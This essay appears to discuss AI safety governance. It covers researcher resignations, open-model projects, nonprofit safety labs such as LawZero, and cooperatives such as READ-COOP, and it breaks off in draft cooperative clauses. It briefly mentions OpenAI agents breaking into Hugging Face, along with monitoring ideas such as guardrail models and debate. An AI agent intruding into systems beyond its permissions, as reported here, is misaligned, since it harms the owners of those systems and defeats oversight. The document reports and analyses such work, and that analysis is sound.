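Some employees had already decided that they could do more good elsewhere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Shortly before, Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as the one at Hugging Face. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when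 it needed to.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, asked others to follow them. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He admits that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he loved his research. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a solution in time.

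His experience suggests a good reason to distrust the usual argument for staying at a frontier lab, which is that a safety researcher does more good inside than outside. She may sincerely believe this, but her high salary, interesting work, friends at the office and perhaps shares worth millions would make it convenient to believe even if it were false. Her work might also make the company look more careful than it is.

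Unlike quiet disagreement, a resignation can also draw public attention, and Coxon's brought a surge of it to the risks of AI. In the same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories. The warnings and resignations may have influenced him, but so may the security incidents, and the timing alone is not enough to tell their effects apart.

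The argument for staying is stronger than it might seem from Bengio's letter, and the best evidence for it is GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reports that OpenAI held the model back because of concerns its own researchers raised. They could raise them because they still worked there and had access to a model that nobody outside could test. If everyone who prioritised safety had left in the summer, the company would still have had a model to release in October, with fewer people willing to object. It could probably have hired replacements, but people who apply after so many departures are likely to be less worried about safety than those who left.

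Staying also makes sense for someone who thinks the worst dangers are still ahead. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. On that view, the most important decisions are still to come, and it would be useful to have careful people take part in them. The weakness of this plan is that there will always be a more important decision next year. A researcher who intends to stay for those decisions would do well to write down beforehand what would make her leave, and to show it to someone outside the lab.

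The two strategies also support each other to some extent. Managers listen to worried researchers partly because those researchers might resign, and would have less reason to listen if nobody ever resigned. METR needs both people like Benton who know how a frontier lab works and people inside the labs who will answer its questions honestly.

In a cooperative, a member who resigned would also lose her vote. Suppose 55 of a laboratory's 100 members oppose releasing a model and 45 support it. If 12 of the opponents resign in protest before the vote, the release goes ahead by 45 votes to 43.

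## Research collectives and nonprofit laboratories in practice

Most people who contribute to open AI projects have no vote on how those projects are run. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language models for anyone to download. Some of these projects had thousands of volunteers, but a company, a research institute or a small core team usually made the final decisions.

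### Who decides in open model projects

Linåker and colleagues started with the 250 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that developers had adapted from popular base models. Community projects were missing, so they added several they already knew. The sample therefore leans towards famous and successful projects. They interviewed developers rather than ordinary volunteers, who might have described the same decisions differently. One of the study's four authors works at Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects.

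The study found five ways of organising a project:

| Type of project | Example | Who has the final say? | Who supplies the computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Llama | Meta | Meta |
| One research institute | OLMo | The institute, Ai2 | Ai2, with help from partners and donors |
| Several research bodies | OpenGPT-X | Ten German organisations, under a grant agreement | German taxpayers |
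| Volunteers with a nonprofit sponsor | Bielik, a Polish model | The founders of the SpeakLeash Foundation | A Polish supercomputing centre |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BLOOM | Hugging Face | A French public supercomputer |

Volunteers can do much of the work without making the main decisions. SpeakLeash had about 100 active members on its Discord server and 3,500 who mostly read posts. Its community gave more than 60,000 answers to a survey on toxic language, but the founders decided how to train the model. One of its developers said few people in Poland knew how to do this, and that involving 300 would be "very unoptimized".

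A training run is hard to divide among volunteers because each part depends on the others, whereas thousands of people can label data or test a finished model separately. Members of a cooperative could still exercise democratic control by voting on whether to train a model and whether to release it, and leave the training to a few specialists. Volunteers had no binding vote on either question in any of the five arrangements.

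Getting enough computing power was one of the most serious obstacles for these projects, especially for grassroots groups. Public supercomputing centres often welcome large projects because they want to test their machines, and some cloud companies give free computing power to researchers who publish their results. Neither normally asks for shares or board seats, so groups that rely on them have more freedom than OpenAI had when it depended on Microsoft. However, a group that receives a grant of computing power for one model may not get another for the next.

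The developers whom Linåker and colleagues interviewed said very little about safety. The researchers find this striking, but they had asked about collaboration, motives and governance, which may partly explain it. Most of the developers wanted to widen access to AI, improve it in neglected languages or make research easier to reproduce. A cooperative whose members joined for those reasons could be thoroughly democratic and still pay little attention to dangerous uses.

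### EleutherAI

EleutherAI's founders met online in 2020 and set out to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described but not released. They relied on other organisations' computers from the start. Google lent them chips through a research programme, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the computing power for GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI released in 2022. The model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. In 2023 the group became a nonprofit, with support from AI companies including Hugging Face and Stability AI, and could employ some of its regular volunteers.

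EleutherAI's staff keep the tightest control where a mistake would affect the most people. They maintain a library for training models, which dozens of outside groups depend on, and another for testing them, which thousands use. The core team listens to suggestions about both libraries but makes the decisions. Volunteers can start other projects on Discord. If the staff have no time for a project that someone suggests, they may ask that person to lead it. A capable volunteer can gain a lot of influence this way, but volunteers cannot vote the core team out.

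EleutherAI publishes its models, data and code. Its Pythia models, from 2023, range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group saved 154 copies of each model at different stages of training so that other researchers could study how a model learns facts and biases. This openness has also exposed the group's mistakes. Its first large dataset, the Pile, included nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. In 2025, the group released a replacement made from public-domain and openly licensed text.

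EleutherAI now focuses more on understanding and testing models than on matching the largest ones. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) listed it among the makers of fully open models, but still used Pythia as the example.

In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text that could help someone make biological weapons from the training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, far more than models given safeguards after training, and removing the text had little effect on their performance on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The result is still useful to anyone who wants to release open weights, and the research did not require a frontier model.

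### BigScience

Hugging Face started BigScience in 2021 as a year-long workshop to train a large multilingual model in the open. It invited 200–300 people and then let anyone join. About 1,000 people from some 250 organisations eventually took part. They divided into working groups on subjects such as data, modelling and the computing cluster. One group compared two possible designs for the model.

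Hugging Face had much more power than the other participants. Between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the project full time, and only its staff dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. Volunteers could argue for a choice, but Hugging Face's chief science officer could make the final decision.

Consulting so many people was slow. An EleutherAI developer told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience was "done by committee", and seemed to consider this a poor way to govern research. In the developer's view, committees produce compromise rather than agreement. This supports Hansmann's argument that collective decision-making is inefficient when people want different things. But it is one person's opinion, from a group that prefers central control, and BigScience still finished a model that no participant outside the largest companies could have afforded alone.

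French public bodies gave BigScience about €3 million worth of computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The resulting model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took about three and a half months on 384 chips. BLOOM was slightly larger than GPT-3 but generally did worse in English.

BigScience released BLOOM under a "responsible AI" licence. Anyone could download and change the model, but the licence prohibited certain uses, such as giving medical advice or predicting whether a person would commit a crime. Anyone who shared the model had to include the same restrictions. Many open-source developers don't regard such a licence as open source, because they think users should be free to run software for any purpose. The licence would also have been difficult to enforce, because BigScience was not a legal entity and so could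 not sue anyone itself, and nobody could recall copies that had already been downloaded.

BigScience ended mainly because its organisers had planned it as a temporary workshop. It had no members with a legal stake in continuing and no income to maintain BLOOM. Its participants took what they had learned to other organisations, including the AI companies Mistral and Cohere. Hugging Face used the experience to improve its products and helped to start a successor project on models that write code. A cooperative could have kept the team and the model together, but only with funding for a second year.

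### LawZero, Resolution and Trillium Labs

These three nonprofit laboratories are not cooperatives, and none is known to let its staff or the public elect its directors.

#### LawZero

LawZero has an appointed board of six, chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. The other directors are Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a former judge, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce, and the president of Mila, an AI institute that Bengio founded. LawZero says this board and a separate advisory council will oversee its strategy and protect its mission. The council includes two former prime ministers, Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand (LawZero, *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*) and Stefan Löfven of Sweden. Such prominent people could draw attention if LawZero abandoned its mission. But Bengio is the only AI researcher on the board, so the other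 directors may find it hard to question his technical judgment.

LawZero's first $30 million came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, according to *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab* (Zeff, 2025). The total had reached about $35 million by the spring of 2026, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026). LawZero had about 30 staff in February 2026 and planned to grow to more than 100 within a year.

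In September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million, or roughly US$215 million. According to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026), the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada. If all of it arrives, taxpayers will have given about six times as much as philanthropists. The two governments can attach conditions to the money, but this gives them much less power than the vote each member state has at CERN.

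LawZero's main result so far is theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) introduced a paper with a mathematical framework and a formal safety case for the Scientist AI. Ordinary language models first learn to predict what a person would write next, whereas a Scientist AI would learn to estimate whether a claim is true. Its training data would distinguish established facts, such as proofs and measurements, from records of what people have said. If many people wrote that the Earth was flat, the model should infer that they were mistaken.

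Bengio told Wiblin that, under certain conditions, there is a mathematical guarantee that such an AI would be extremely unlikely to cause harm of its own accord. The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse by people, and only experiments can show whether real training comes close enough to the conditions. LawZero plans to train small models in this way and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It will also adapt existing open-weight models, which is quicker but does not provide the guarantee.

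#### Resolution

Resolution aims to have 40–80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who left a permanent university post to study the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They did not name a board or funders when they announced the laboratory. They hope to raise at least ten times their initial $100–150 million if the early research goes well.

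A few research directors will report to Irving and have considerable freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire. This should protect unusual ideas, but unless that freedom is written into Resolution's bylaws, its leaders could withdraw it as easily as Google could withdraw DeepMind's. The founders admit that by hiring mostly experienced researchers, they may leave fewer opportunities for younger ones. They may later pass some of their funding to smaller groups.

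Resolution is too new to have much research of its own, but its founders brought established programmes with them. Irving's team at the Institute ran a £30 million fund for alignment research, and Murfet's group, Timaeus, has applied its theory to models with about a billion parameters.

#### Trillium Labs

Trillium Labs is at an even earlier stage. In May 2026 its Hugging Face page listed one team member and no models, and in November Lambert was still describing it as new. There is too little information to judge its governance or results. Lambert's talks suggest possible research topics, including how to create open collections of training tasks and how to predict the results of an expensive training run from cheaper ones.

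The AI Alliance's nonprofit laboratory gives its members more influence, but those members are organisations, which makes it more like a research consortium than a cooperative of researchers. When the AI Alliance (2025) incorporated it, the founding co-chairs of its board came from IBM and Meta. Representatives of 20 of the more than 180 member organisations sat on the committee that guides the projects.

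### The resource gap

Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $7.6 million an hour. At that rate, it would take in the whole budget of an outside project within a day or so:

| Project | Money | Time for Anthropic to take in as much |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, donations up to spring 2026 | $35 million | 5 hours |
| Redwood Research, one grant | $36 million | 5 hours |
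| Resolution, initial target | $100–150 million | 13–20 hours |
| Ai2, public and corporate funding for open AI infrastructure | $152 million | 20 hours |
| LawZero, maximum government funding | About $215 million | 28 hours |

Together these total less than $600 million, much of which the laboratories had not yet received. Anthropic's share sale was worth about $81 billion, nearly 140 times as much, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Anthropic spends heavily on serving its customers, so not all of its revenue is available for research. But the outside laboratories also have to spread their money over several years. The Ai2 figure comes from Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), and slightly more than half of that money came from the chipmaker Nvidia.

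The gap could narrow if more people who became rich from AI funded safety research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a further $40 billion a year could depend on two stock market listings. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the main funders and was among LawZero's first donors. The new money would help, but it would also tie the budgets of outside laboratories to the share prices of companies they may need to criticise. If those prices fell after a serious accident, funding for safety research could shrink when it was most needed.

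Groups outside the frontier labs can still train respectable models. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a model from Marin, an open project with nonprofit funding. Snowball has 67 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion at a time, and it was trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By Marin's own tests, it is 9–15 months behind the best open-weight models of a similar size.

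A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For Snowball, this gives

6 × 2 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10²³ operations

At 400 trillion useful operations a second and $2 an hour for each chip, the training run would cost about $170,000. The real cost must have been higher, because models of this type use chips less efficiently and the estimate leaves out salaries, experiments and post-training. But the run used only about a third as much computing as BLOOM, and less than 1/800 of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's law.

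Small laboratories are short of post-training data as well as money. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, points out that the first language models learned from text that people had already put online for other reasons, such as Wikipedia and computer code. Post-training instead needs tasks, such as a programming problem with an automatic way to check the answer, and no comparable public supply exists. Feuer says that other new laboratories buy private data and hire large engineering teams. A group of small laboratories could share the cost of making tasks, since one laboratory's use of a task would not stop another from using it.

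### What a laboratory can study without training a frontier model

A lot of useful safety research needs only a small model, or none at all. Resolution's founders are interested in debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is more convincing. They want to prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough training, the risk of unsafe behaviour would become tolerably low. They also want to know whether training would reach the safe outcome, since proving that one exists is little use if training never gets there. They don't expect to prove any of this for real neural networks, so they will also need experiments.

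Other research needs access to a frontier model but not the ability to train one. For example, Redwood Research, a nonprofit, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It could not have done this by studying a small model of its own.

Resolution wants to use frontier models partly as research assistants. Its founders expect this to require a very large number of tokens, which AI companies charge for. Some of the money it raises for independent research will therefore probably go to the frontier labs.

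Researchers need frontier-scale training to find out whether a method that works on small models still works on the largest, though sometimes they can instead train a series of models of increasing size and extrapolate from the results. This works fairly well for the first stage of training, but Lambert lists the equivalent for reinforcement learning among the questions that published research has neglected. He writes that post-training went from a fairly light process to the main source of progress at the frontier in about 18 months. Until researchers can extrapolate reliably, a small laboratory may not know whether its discovery would matter to a large one.

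### Whether outside work will arrive in time

The main criticism of LawZero is that Scientist AI may come too late to matter, because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio thinks a convincing demonstration will take another year or two of engineering. A frontier-scale model would then cost billions. Even if Canada and Germany paid the whole C$300 million, the money would cover only about a tenth of a $2 billion training run. Resolution's founders, who face the same problem, think superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

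Bengio replies that Scientist AI could be useful without replacing existing models, because developers could first use it as a guardrail around the agents they already have. They could also keep most of their current methods, including the same kinds of neural network and much of the same data. Above all, he argues that the high stakes make it foolish to rely only on the companies' approach, even if nobody can promise that his own will work.

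The high stakes are a good reason to fund LawZero, but they would justify funding almost any plausible safety project and do not make this one faster. The guardrail is a better reply, although a small predictor might not understand the plans of a much more capable agent. Bengio's longer-term solution is to use one model as both agent and guardrail. A frontier lab would then have to train its own model in the new way, and he told Wiblin that the companies are too absorbed in competing to consider a different method. Wiblin suggested that a company that was already losing might take the risk, but neither named one.

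Research that companies can use without changing how they train their models is more likely to arrive in time. EleutherAI's testing library spread quickly because developers only had to download it. LawZero's experiments with open-weight models could have a similar advantage. If the experiments made a model more honest without making it less capable, a company could try the method on its own models within months. But if they failed, LawZero would still not know whether training from scratch would work, because the adapted models lack the mathematical guarantee.

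## AI cooperatives owned by their users

READ-COOP, an Austrian cooperative with about 270 members, develops its own AI models and sells access to them. Its service, Transkribus, turns pictures of old handwriting into searchable text, mainly for archives, libraries and historians. Unlike the volunteers at EleutherAI or BigScience, READ-COOP's members can vote out the board. It is the closest existing match to a research cooperative, although most of its members use the research rather than carry it out.

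Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) report in *The artificial intelligence cooperative* that they searched for a year for a legal cooperative, other than READ-COOP, that develops and hosts its own AI for other people to use, and found none. Their article is the fullest account of READ-COOP, but nearly all of them have helped to run the cooperative, and one of the two peer reviewers had not approved the article by October 2025. Melissa Terras, a member of READ-COOP's first board, is almost certainly the "Melissa Torres" in Andi's essay.

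### How READ-COOP began

Two research projects did most of the work of developing Transkribus, READ-COOP's product, between 2013 and 2019. They had €10.6 million of European Union funding, so READ-COOP did not have to pay for that work. By early 2019, Transkribus had 20,000 registered users, and more than 60 institutions and projects had signed agreements to work with it. Its developers thought the training data alone would cost €2–3 million to recreate.

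Günter Mühlberger, who led the second project, had suggested a cooperative in the 2015 grant application. He liked that members could sell their shares only at face value, so nobody could speculate in them. The organisations that help universities start companies were less keen, because they were used to firms in which the university holds shares.

The grant ended on 30 June 2019, and the members founded READ-COOP the next day. The €30,000 of capital required by European law came from the first members' shares and from contracts Mühlberger had already won, including work for the national archives of the Netherlands and Finland. The University of Innsbruck provided office space and computers until the cooperative had enough income. READ-COOP is therefore good evidence that a cooperative can keep a research product going, but not that one could have funded the original research.

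### Who controls it

An individual joins READ-COOP by buying one share for €250 and gets one vote. Under its *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE with limited liability* (2022), an institution gets one vote for every four shares, up to five votes for 20 shares, which cost €5,000. Large institutions therefore have more influence than they would under one member, one vote, but they can't buy more than five votes. Investors who don't use the service can also join, though the law limits their votes to 25% of the total.

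READ-COOP's members elect between two and five directors for terms of up to three years, and can dismiss them. At least two directors are employees. Staff otherwise have little formal power. In October 2024, only seven of the cooperative's 36 employees were members.

Most users have no vote either. The Brazilian programme InovaCoop counted 271 members in February 2026 and more than 500,000 registered users, or over 1,800 users for each member. Turnout has fallen as the membership has grown. In 2020, 62% of the 55 members attended the annual meeting or sent a proxy. In 2025, 29% of 255 did, although the number taking part had risen from 34 to 75. Terras and colleagues point out that this turnout is still unusually high for a cooperative.

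Under READ-COOP's statutes, members can change its legal form or dissolve it with three-quarters of the votes cast. This is weaker protection against a sale than Terras and colleagues suggest when they write that every co-owner would have to agree before it could become a conventional business. Members with half of all the votes must attend the first meeting, but if too few come, a second meeting can decide with any turnout. If turnout matched that of 2025, when members with 41% of the votes attended, about 30% of all the votes would be enough.

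READ-COOP has no asset lock, so if it dissolves, its members can share out whatever remains after its debts or give the money to an organisation with similar aims. If €10 million remained, 271 members would get about €37,000 each on average. An archive that depended on Transkribus might still vote to keep it running, but a historian who had finished her research would have less reason to.

READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past* promises that the cooperative will reinvest all its profits. Its statutes partly support this, since shares earn no interest and departing members have no claim on the reserves. But the statutes also let members vote for a refund in proportion to their shares, purchases or work, so full reinvestment is partly a policy that members could change.

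### How READ-COOP pays for research

READ-COOP's membership fees bring in little. Individuals pay €62.50 a year and institutions pay €250, so the 227 members in October 2024 would have paid about €38,000 a year in total. The cooperative depends mainly on customers, who buy credits to process pages, take out subscriptions or commission large transcription projects. The basic service was free until October 2020, and users still get 100 free credits a month.

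In early 2024, READ-COOP reduced its workforce slightly, to the equivalent of about 21 full-time posts. Staff costs then fell from 85% of turnover to 70%. Worker cooperatives tend to cut pay before jobs, but customers control READ-COOP. If each post cost €60,000 a year, turnover would have been about €1.8 million, roughly what the EU had spent each year on the two research projects. But READ-COOP also had to run a service for hundreds of thousands of people.

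READ-COOP keeps research affordable partly by adapting other people's work. Its early recognition software came from university partners in the EU projects. Its newer models build on TrOCR, a published text-recognition model, which it trained further on about 180,000 pages of handwriting. It worked with Berlin's natural history museum to develop another kind of model, which reads a page and puts the information into a table. Outside grants also help, such as one from the Gates Foundation to transcribe Nigerian health records.

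Members contribute more through their documents than through their fees. READ-COOP trained a Dutch model on 18 million words from members including Amsterdam's city archives and the Dutch national archives. The model gets about 4.9% of characters wrong. These members had good reason to share their data because they would use the model themselves.

It is hard to tell how much the research has achieved since EU funding ended. Terras and colleagues report a general improvement in accuracy since 2016, but the average error rate for handwriting, about 5%, is close to the figure they give for early 2019. People now use Transkribus on a wider range of scripts, so the average may understate progress.

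READ-COOP does not try to compete with frontier labs. In *Bringing AI back to the community* (Park, 2026), its directors said they would connect Transkribus to existing large language models rather than build their own from scratch. Users will have to agree before an outside model processes their documents. Relying on outside models is sensible for a small cooperative, but it makes READ-COOP a customer of companies that could also replace it. General-purpose models are getting better at reading old handwriting, and Transkribus (2026) announced that its 2026 user conference would open with the board's assessment of how to respond.

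#### What a safety laboratory could not copy

READ-COOP sells access to models that it does not publish. Users can export their own documents and training data, but not the models. Terras and colleagues fear that large AI companies would copy anything the cooperative released and take its customers. Some members objected to the secrecy in a 2023 survey. A safety laboratory would find this secrecy harder to justify, because safety methods do the most good when every developer can use them.

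READ-COOP also works on problems its customers already have, and they can judge the results for themselves. An archivist can compare a transcription with the original page and count the mistakes. If a laboratory told her that a new training method made a model less likely to deceive, she would have no comparable way to check, and probably no reason of her own to pay for the method.

Only 34 people replied to the survey, most of them early and active members. Of these, 62% thought that cooperative ownership made technology providers more transparent, but only 21% thought it made them more effective. About a quarter complained about costs. Members seem to think that user control improved their relationship with READ-COOP more than it improved the technology.

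### Starting with inference

In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (2026), Nathan Schneider, an American academic who studies cooperatives, explains that he was looking for a part of AI that a cooperative could run without much capital. He settled on inference, the running of a trained model to answer a user's request. The cost of inference rises with use, so a cooperative can start with a few people and pay its suppliers from their dues.

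He registered the Inference Cooperative's web address in late September 2026 and had a basic chat service running within a day or two. The service combines existing open-source software with open-weights models, many of them Chinese, which run on other organisations' computers. Members can choose a model for reasons such as privacy or its use of renewable energy.

Inference Cooperative's *AI, governed together* sets dues on a sliding scale from $5 a month. Every member gets a vote and a $15 monthly credit, whatever they pay. If 25 members pay $5 and 25 pay $15, the cooperative collects $500. If they all used their full credit, and it cost the cooperative its face value, the bill would be $750. The scheme therefore covers its costs only if some members use much less than their credit or pay more than they use. The cooperative expects to change its prices as use grows, and members will decide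 how.

#### Two charters

The cooperative's first charter gave Schneider all the power but required this to change once there were 50 members. That took about a month. The members then agreed to a second charter, which lets them adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager.

A fixed number of members is a good trigger for handing over power because anyone can count them. By contrast, OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival depended on OpenAI's judgment of whether the rival was careful. A founder could still keep power by refusing to admit a fiftieth member, so adding a deadline would strengthen the rule.

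The members' legal position is less secure than it appears from the charter. Metagov, a nonprofit research network that Schneider co-leads, is the cooperative's fiscal sponsor, so it must keep legal control of the cooperative's money. If the members dismissed Schneider, they would depend on Metagov to carry out the decision. They have not tried to dismiss him, and the cooperative was only about two months old when he described it.

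#### The Public AI Inference Utility

Schneider also advised the founders of the Public AI Inference Utility, a consumer cooperative that gives people access to Switzerland's public models. The Utility does not have to recover the cost of training them. READ-COOP had a similar start, with public money paying for the expensive early work and a cooperative then running the service.

Neither inference cooperative does the main work of a research laboratory. Members can decide which models to offer and stop using one they distrust, but they can't change how its developer trained it. The cooperatives also depend on somebody continuing to release good models. Without new releases, they could keep running their existing models, but these would gradually fall behind.

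### Why training and research need money first

Schneider's argument does not extend to training. If developing a model costs F and serving each member costs c, then each of n members must pay

F/n + c

An inference cooperative that uses somebody else's model has almost no fixed costs, but one that trains its own has to fund the training before anybody can use the model.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, the training would cost $8.75 million. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, so at the same rates a member who used a million tokens a month would need about 20 cents' worth of computing.

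| Members | Each member's share of training | Each member's inference per month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $175,000 | $0.20 |
| 5,000 | $1,750 | $0.20 |
| 500,000 | $17.50 | $0.20 |

Actual inference costs more than this because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text. The cooperative avoids the expense of buying chips only because its suppliers have already bought them and rent out the computers by use. If it bought its own, it would need capital too.

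Research is even harder to fund through dues. If a project to detect deception in AI models cost $2 million and had a one-in-five chance of success, members would have to pay before they knew whether it would work. Members who stopped paying could also still use the published findings, whereas an inference cooperative can cut off anyone who stops paying.

An inference cooperative could set aside some of its income for research, but it would need to be large. If 5,000 members each paid $15 a month, a tenth of their dues would come to $90,000 a year, which might not pay for one researcher. Universities could contribute more. Schneider has proposed a separate inference cooperative for American academic institutions and was still discussing it with them in November 2026. If 20 universities each spent $2 million a year through it and reserved 5% for research, their combined research fund would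 be $2 million a year.

### Staying democratic while raising money

Outside money could make up the difference, but it might weaken members' control. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium (2026), a New York centre that supports cooperatives running online services, scheduled a talk on this problem for 5 November. The speaker was studying how funding, legal structure, governance and control over knowledge affect the independence of community-owned AI projects. The research was at an early stage, and the talk was meant to raise questions for discussion.

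In an earlier article, the same researcher argued that such projects can stay democratic only if changes in finance, governance and infrastructure protect them from capture by companies. READ-COOP partly supports this. Its members have controlled it for seven years, but it started with a public grant, which is much easier to reconcile with member control than an investment that has to earn a return, and it limits investors' votes. There are too few other AI cooperatives to test whether one could stay under its members' control without these advantages.

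The movement's own writers are often critical of it. *Cooperative AI?*, by Trebor Scholz and Stefano Tortorici, warns that cooperatives tend to resemble investor-owned firms as they grow, with managers taking over decisions. Its main example is Mondragon, a large network of cooperatives from Spain's Basque Country, most of whose workers are not members. Some cooperative banks have become hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, and several trade on stock exchanges.

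Scholz and Tortorici also question who gets to join. They cite a 2022 study that found white men held a disproportionate share of the capital and leadership in American worker cooperatives. One cause is the high cost of joining. A bus cooperative, for example, may expect each member to bring a bus. An AI laboratory that relied on its members for capital would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

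They think the most plausible answer is shared ownership, in which public institutions provide money and computing without taking control. A city might, for example, hold a minority stake in a cooperative data centre. This would reduce the need for private investors, but a government that supplied most of the money could still influence decisions by threatening to withdraw it.

Andi complains that there is too much discussion and too few working examples. Hypha is trying to produce one with CanTrust, another Canadian cooperative. Love's *Co-op AI Aims to Offer an Alternative to Corporate Platforms* describes an early study of whether they could build AI tools that run on a cooperative's own computers. A cooperative could use these tools to search 15 years of client files without sending them to an outside company. Like the Inference Cooperative, the project would give users more control over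 existing models, and it has no plans for safety research.

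## Governance principles a new cooperative could adopt

Members of READ-COOP and the Inference Cooperative can dismiss the people who run them, but neither cooperative does research that might be dangerous to publish. A safety laboratory would need rules for handling dangerous findings and models before it produced any. Its founders could start with Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources and more recent governance proposals for AI companies.

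### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that manage fisheries, pastures, forests and water without dividing them up or leaving them to the government. One of her examples in *Governing the commons* (1990) is a fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers were fighting over the best spots in the early 1970s. Over the next decade they worked out a rota in which they draw lots for places each September, then move one place east every day until January and one place west every day until May. Anyone who takes a good spot out of turn meets the person entitled to it, so the fishers can enforce the rota themselves, and they have settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse.

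Ostrom drew on such cases to identify eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies them to data, computing, models, evaluation tools and energy.

| Ostrom's principle | For shared AI resources |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Define what the members share, such as a dataset or a model, and who the members are |
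| Rules that fit local conditions | Match what members may take to what they contribute |
| Collective choice | Let most of the people affected by a rule take part in changing it |
| Monitoring | Audit the sources of data, the behaviour of models, and the use of computing and energy |
| Graduated sanctions | Match the penalty to the offence |
| Conflict resolution | Give members a quick and cheap way to settle disputes |
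| The right to organise | Obtain legal recognition for the cooperative, trust or foundation |
| Nested layers | Place small projects inside larger bodies that supply what they lack |

Garrido-Merchán considers graduated sanctions the least developed of these principles in AI. For example, when hospitals train a model together without pooling patient records, they can expel a hospital that sends corrupted updates, but they have no milder penalty. Garrido-Merchán also warns that a well-run group may still depend on the few companies with enough computing power, and that releasing a model's weights does not share control of the data and computers behind it. These are one researcher's judgments of published examples, not measurements.

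Ostrom studied groups of 50 to 15,000 people who relied heavily on a shared resource for their income and could seriously harm one another but not outsiders. She deliberately excluded harm to outsiders, the kind of risk that matters most for AI. In the Alanya fishery, the victim of cheating sees it at once and objects. If researchers skip a safety check, the victim may be a stranger who never learns that the check existed, and every member may gain from skipping it. A laboratory therefore needs some monitors who answer to people other than its members, in addition to the kind in Ostrom's cases, who use the resource themselves or answer to its users.

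### A formal say for staff

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, which Nathan Schneider wrote with Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, suggests how frontier companies could share power without becoming cooperatives. Committees of workers, from engineers to support staff, would have a say in decisions that managers usually make. A rotating council of experts and members of the public could hold a seat on the board. When a test left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, "evaluation juries" would score how serious the result was. An outside organisation could hold a "golden share", which would let it stop specific violations of the company's mission.

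Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. This increases the staff's power as a group, but an employee with 1,000 shares still has ten times the votes of one with 100.

Schneider, Siddarth and Stein accept that employees may lack the information to decide well, and may not act in the public interest when a few of them could become very rich. Members of the public who are consulted have no stake in the profits, but they have no power either. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that most participatory projects only inform or consult people, often after developers have made the main design choices. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI's experiments with public input remained disconnected from its decisions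 about releases. People affected by a laboratory's work therefore need votes as well as consultation.

### Ten model clauses

These clauses are for an imaginary laboratory with 100 staff. A lawyer would have to adapt them to its legal form. The numbers are only starting points, since no study shows that a limit of 25% works better than one of 20%.

> **Purpose.** The laboratory studies how to make AI safe, for the benefit of everyone and not only its members. It will not train a model more capable than the best one already released to the public, sell exclusive rights to its research or models, or do military work.

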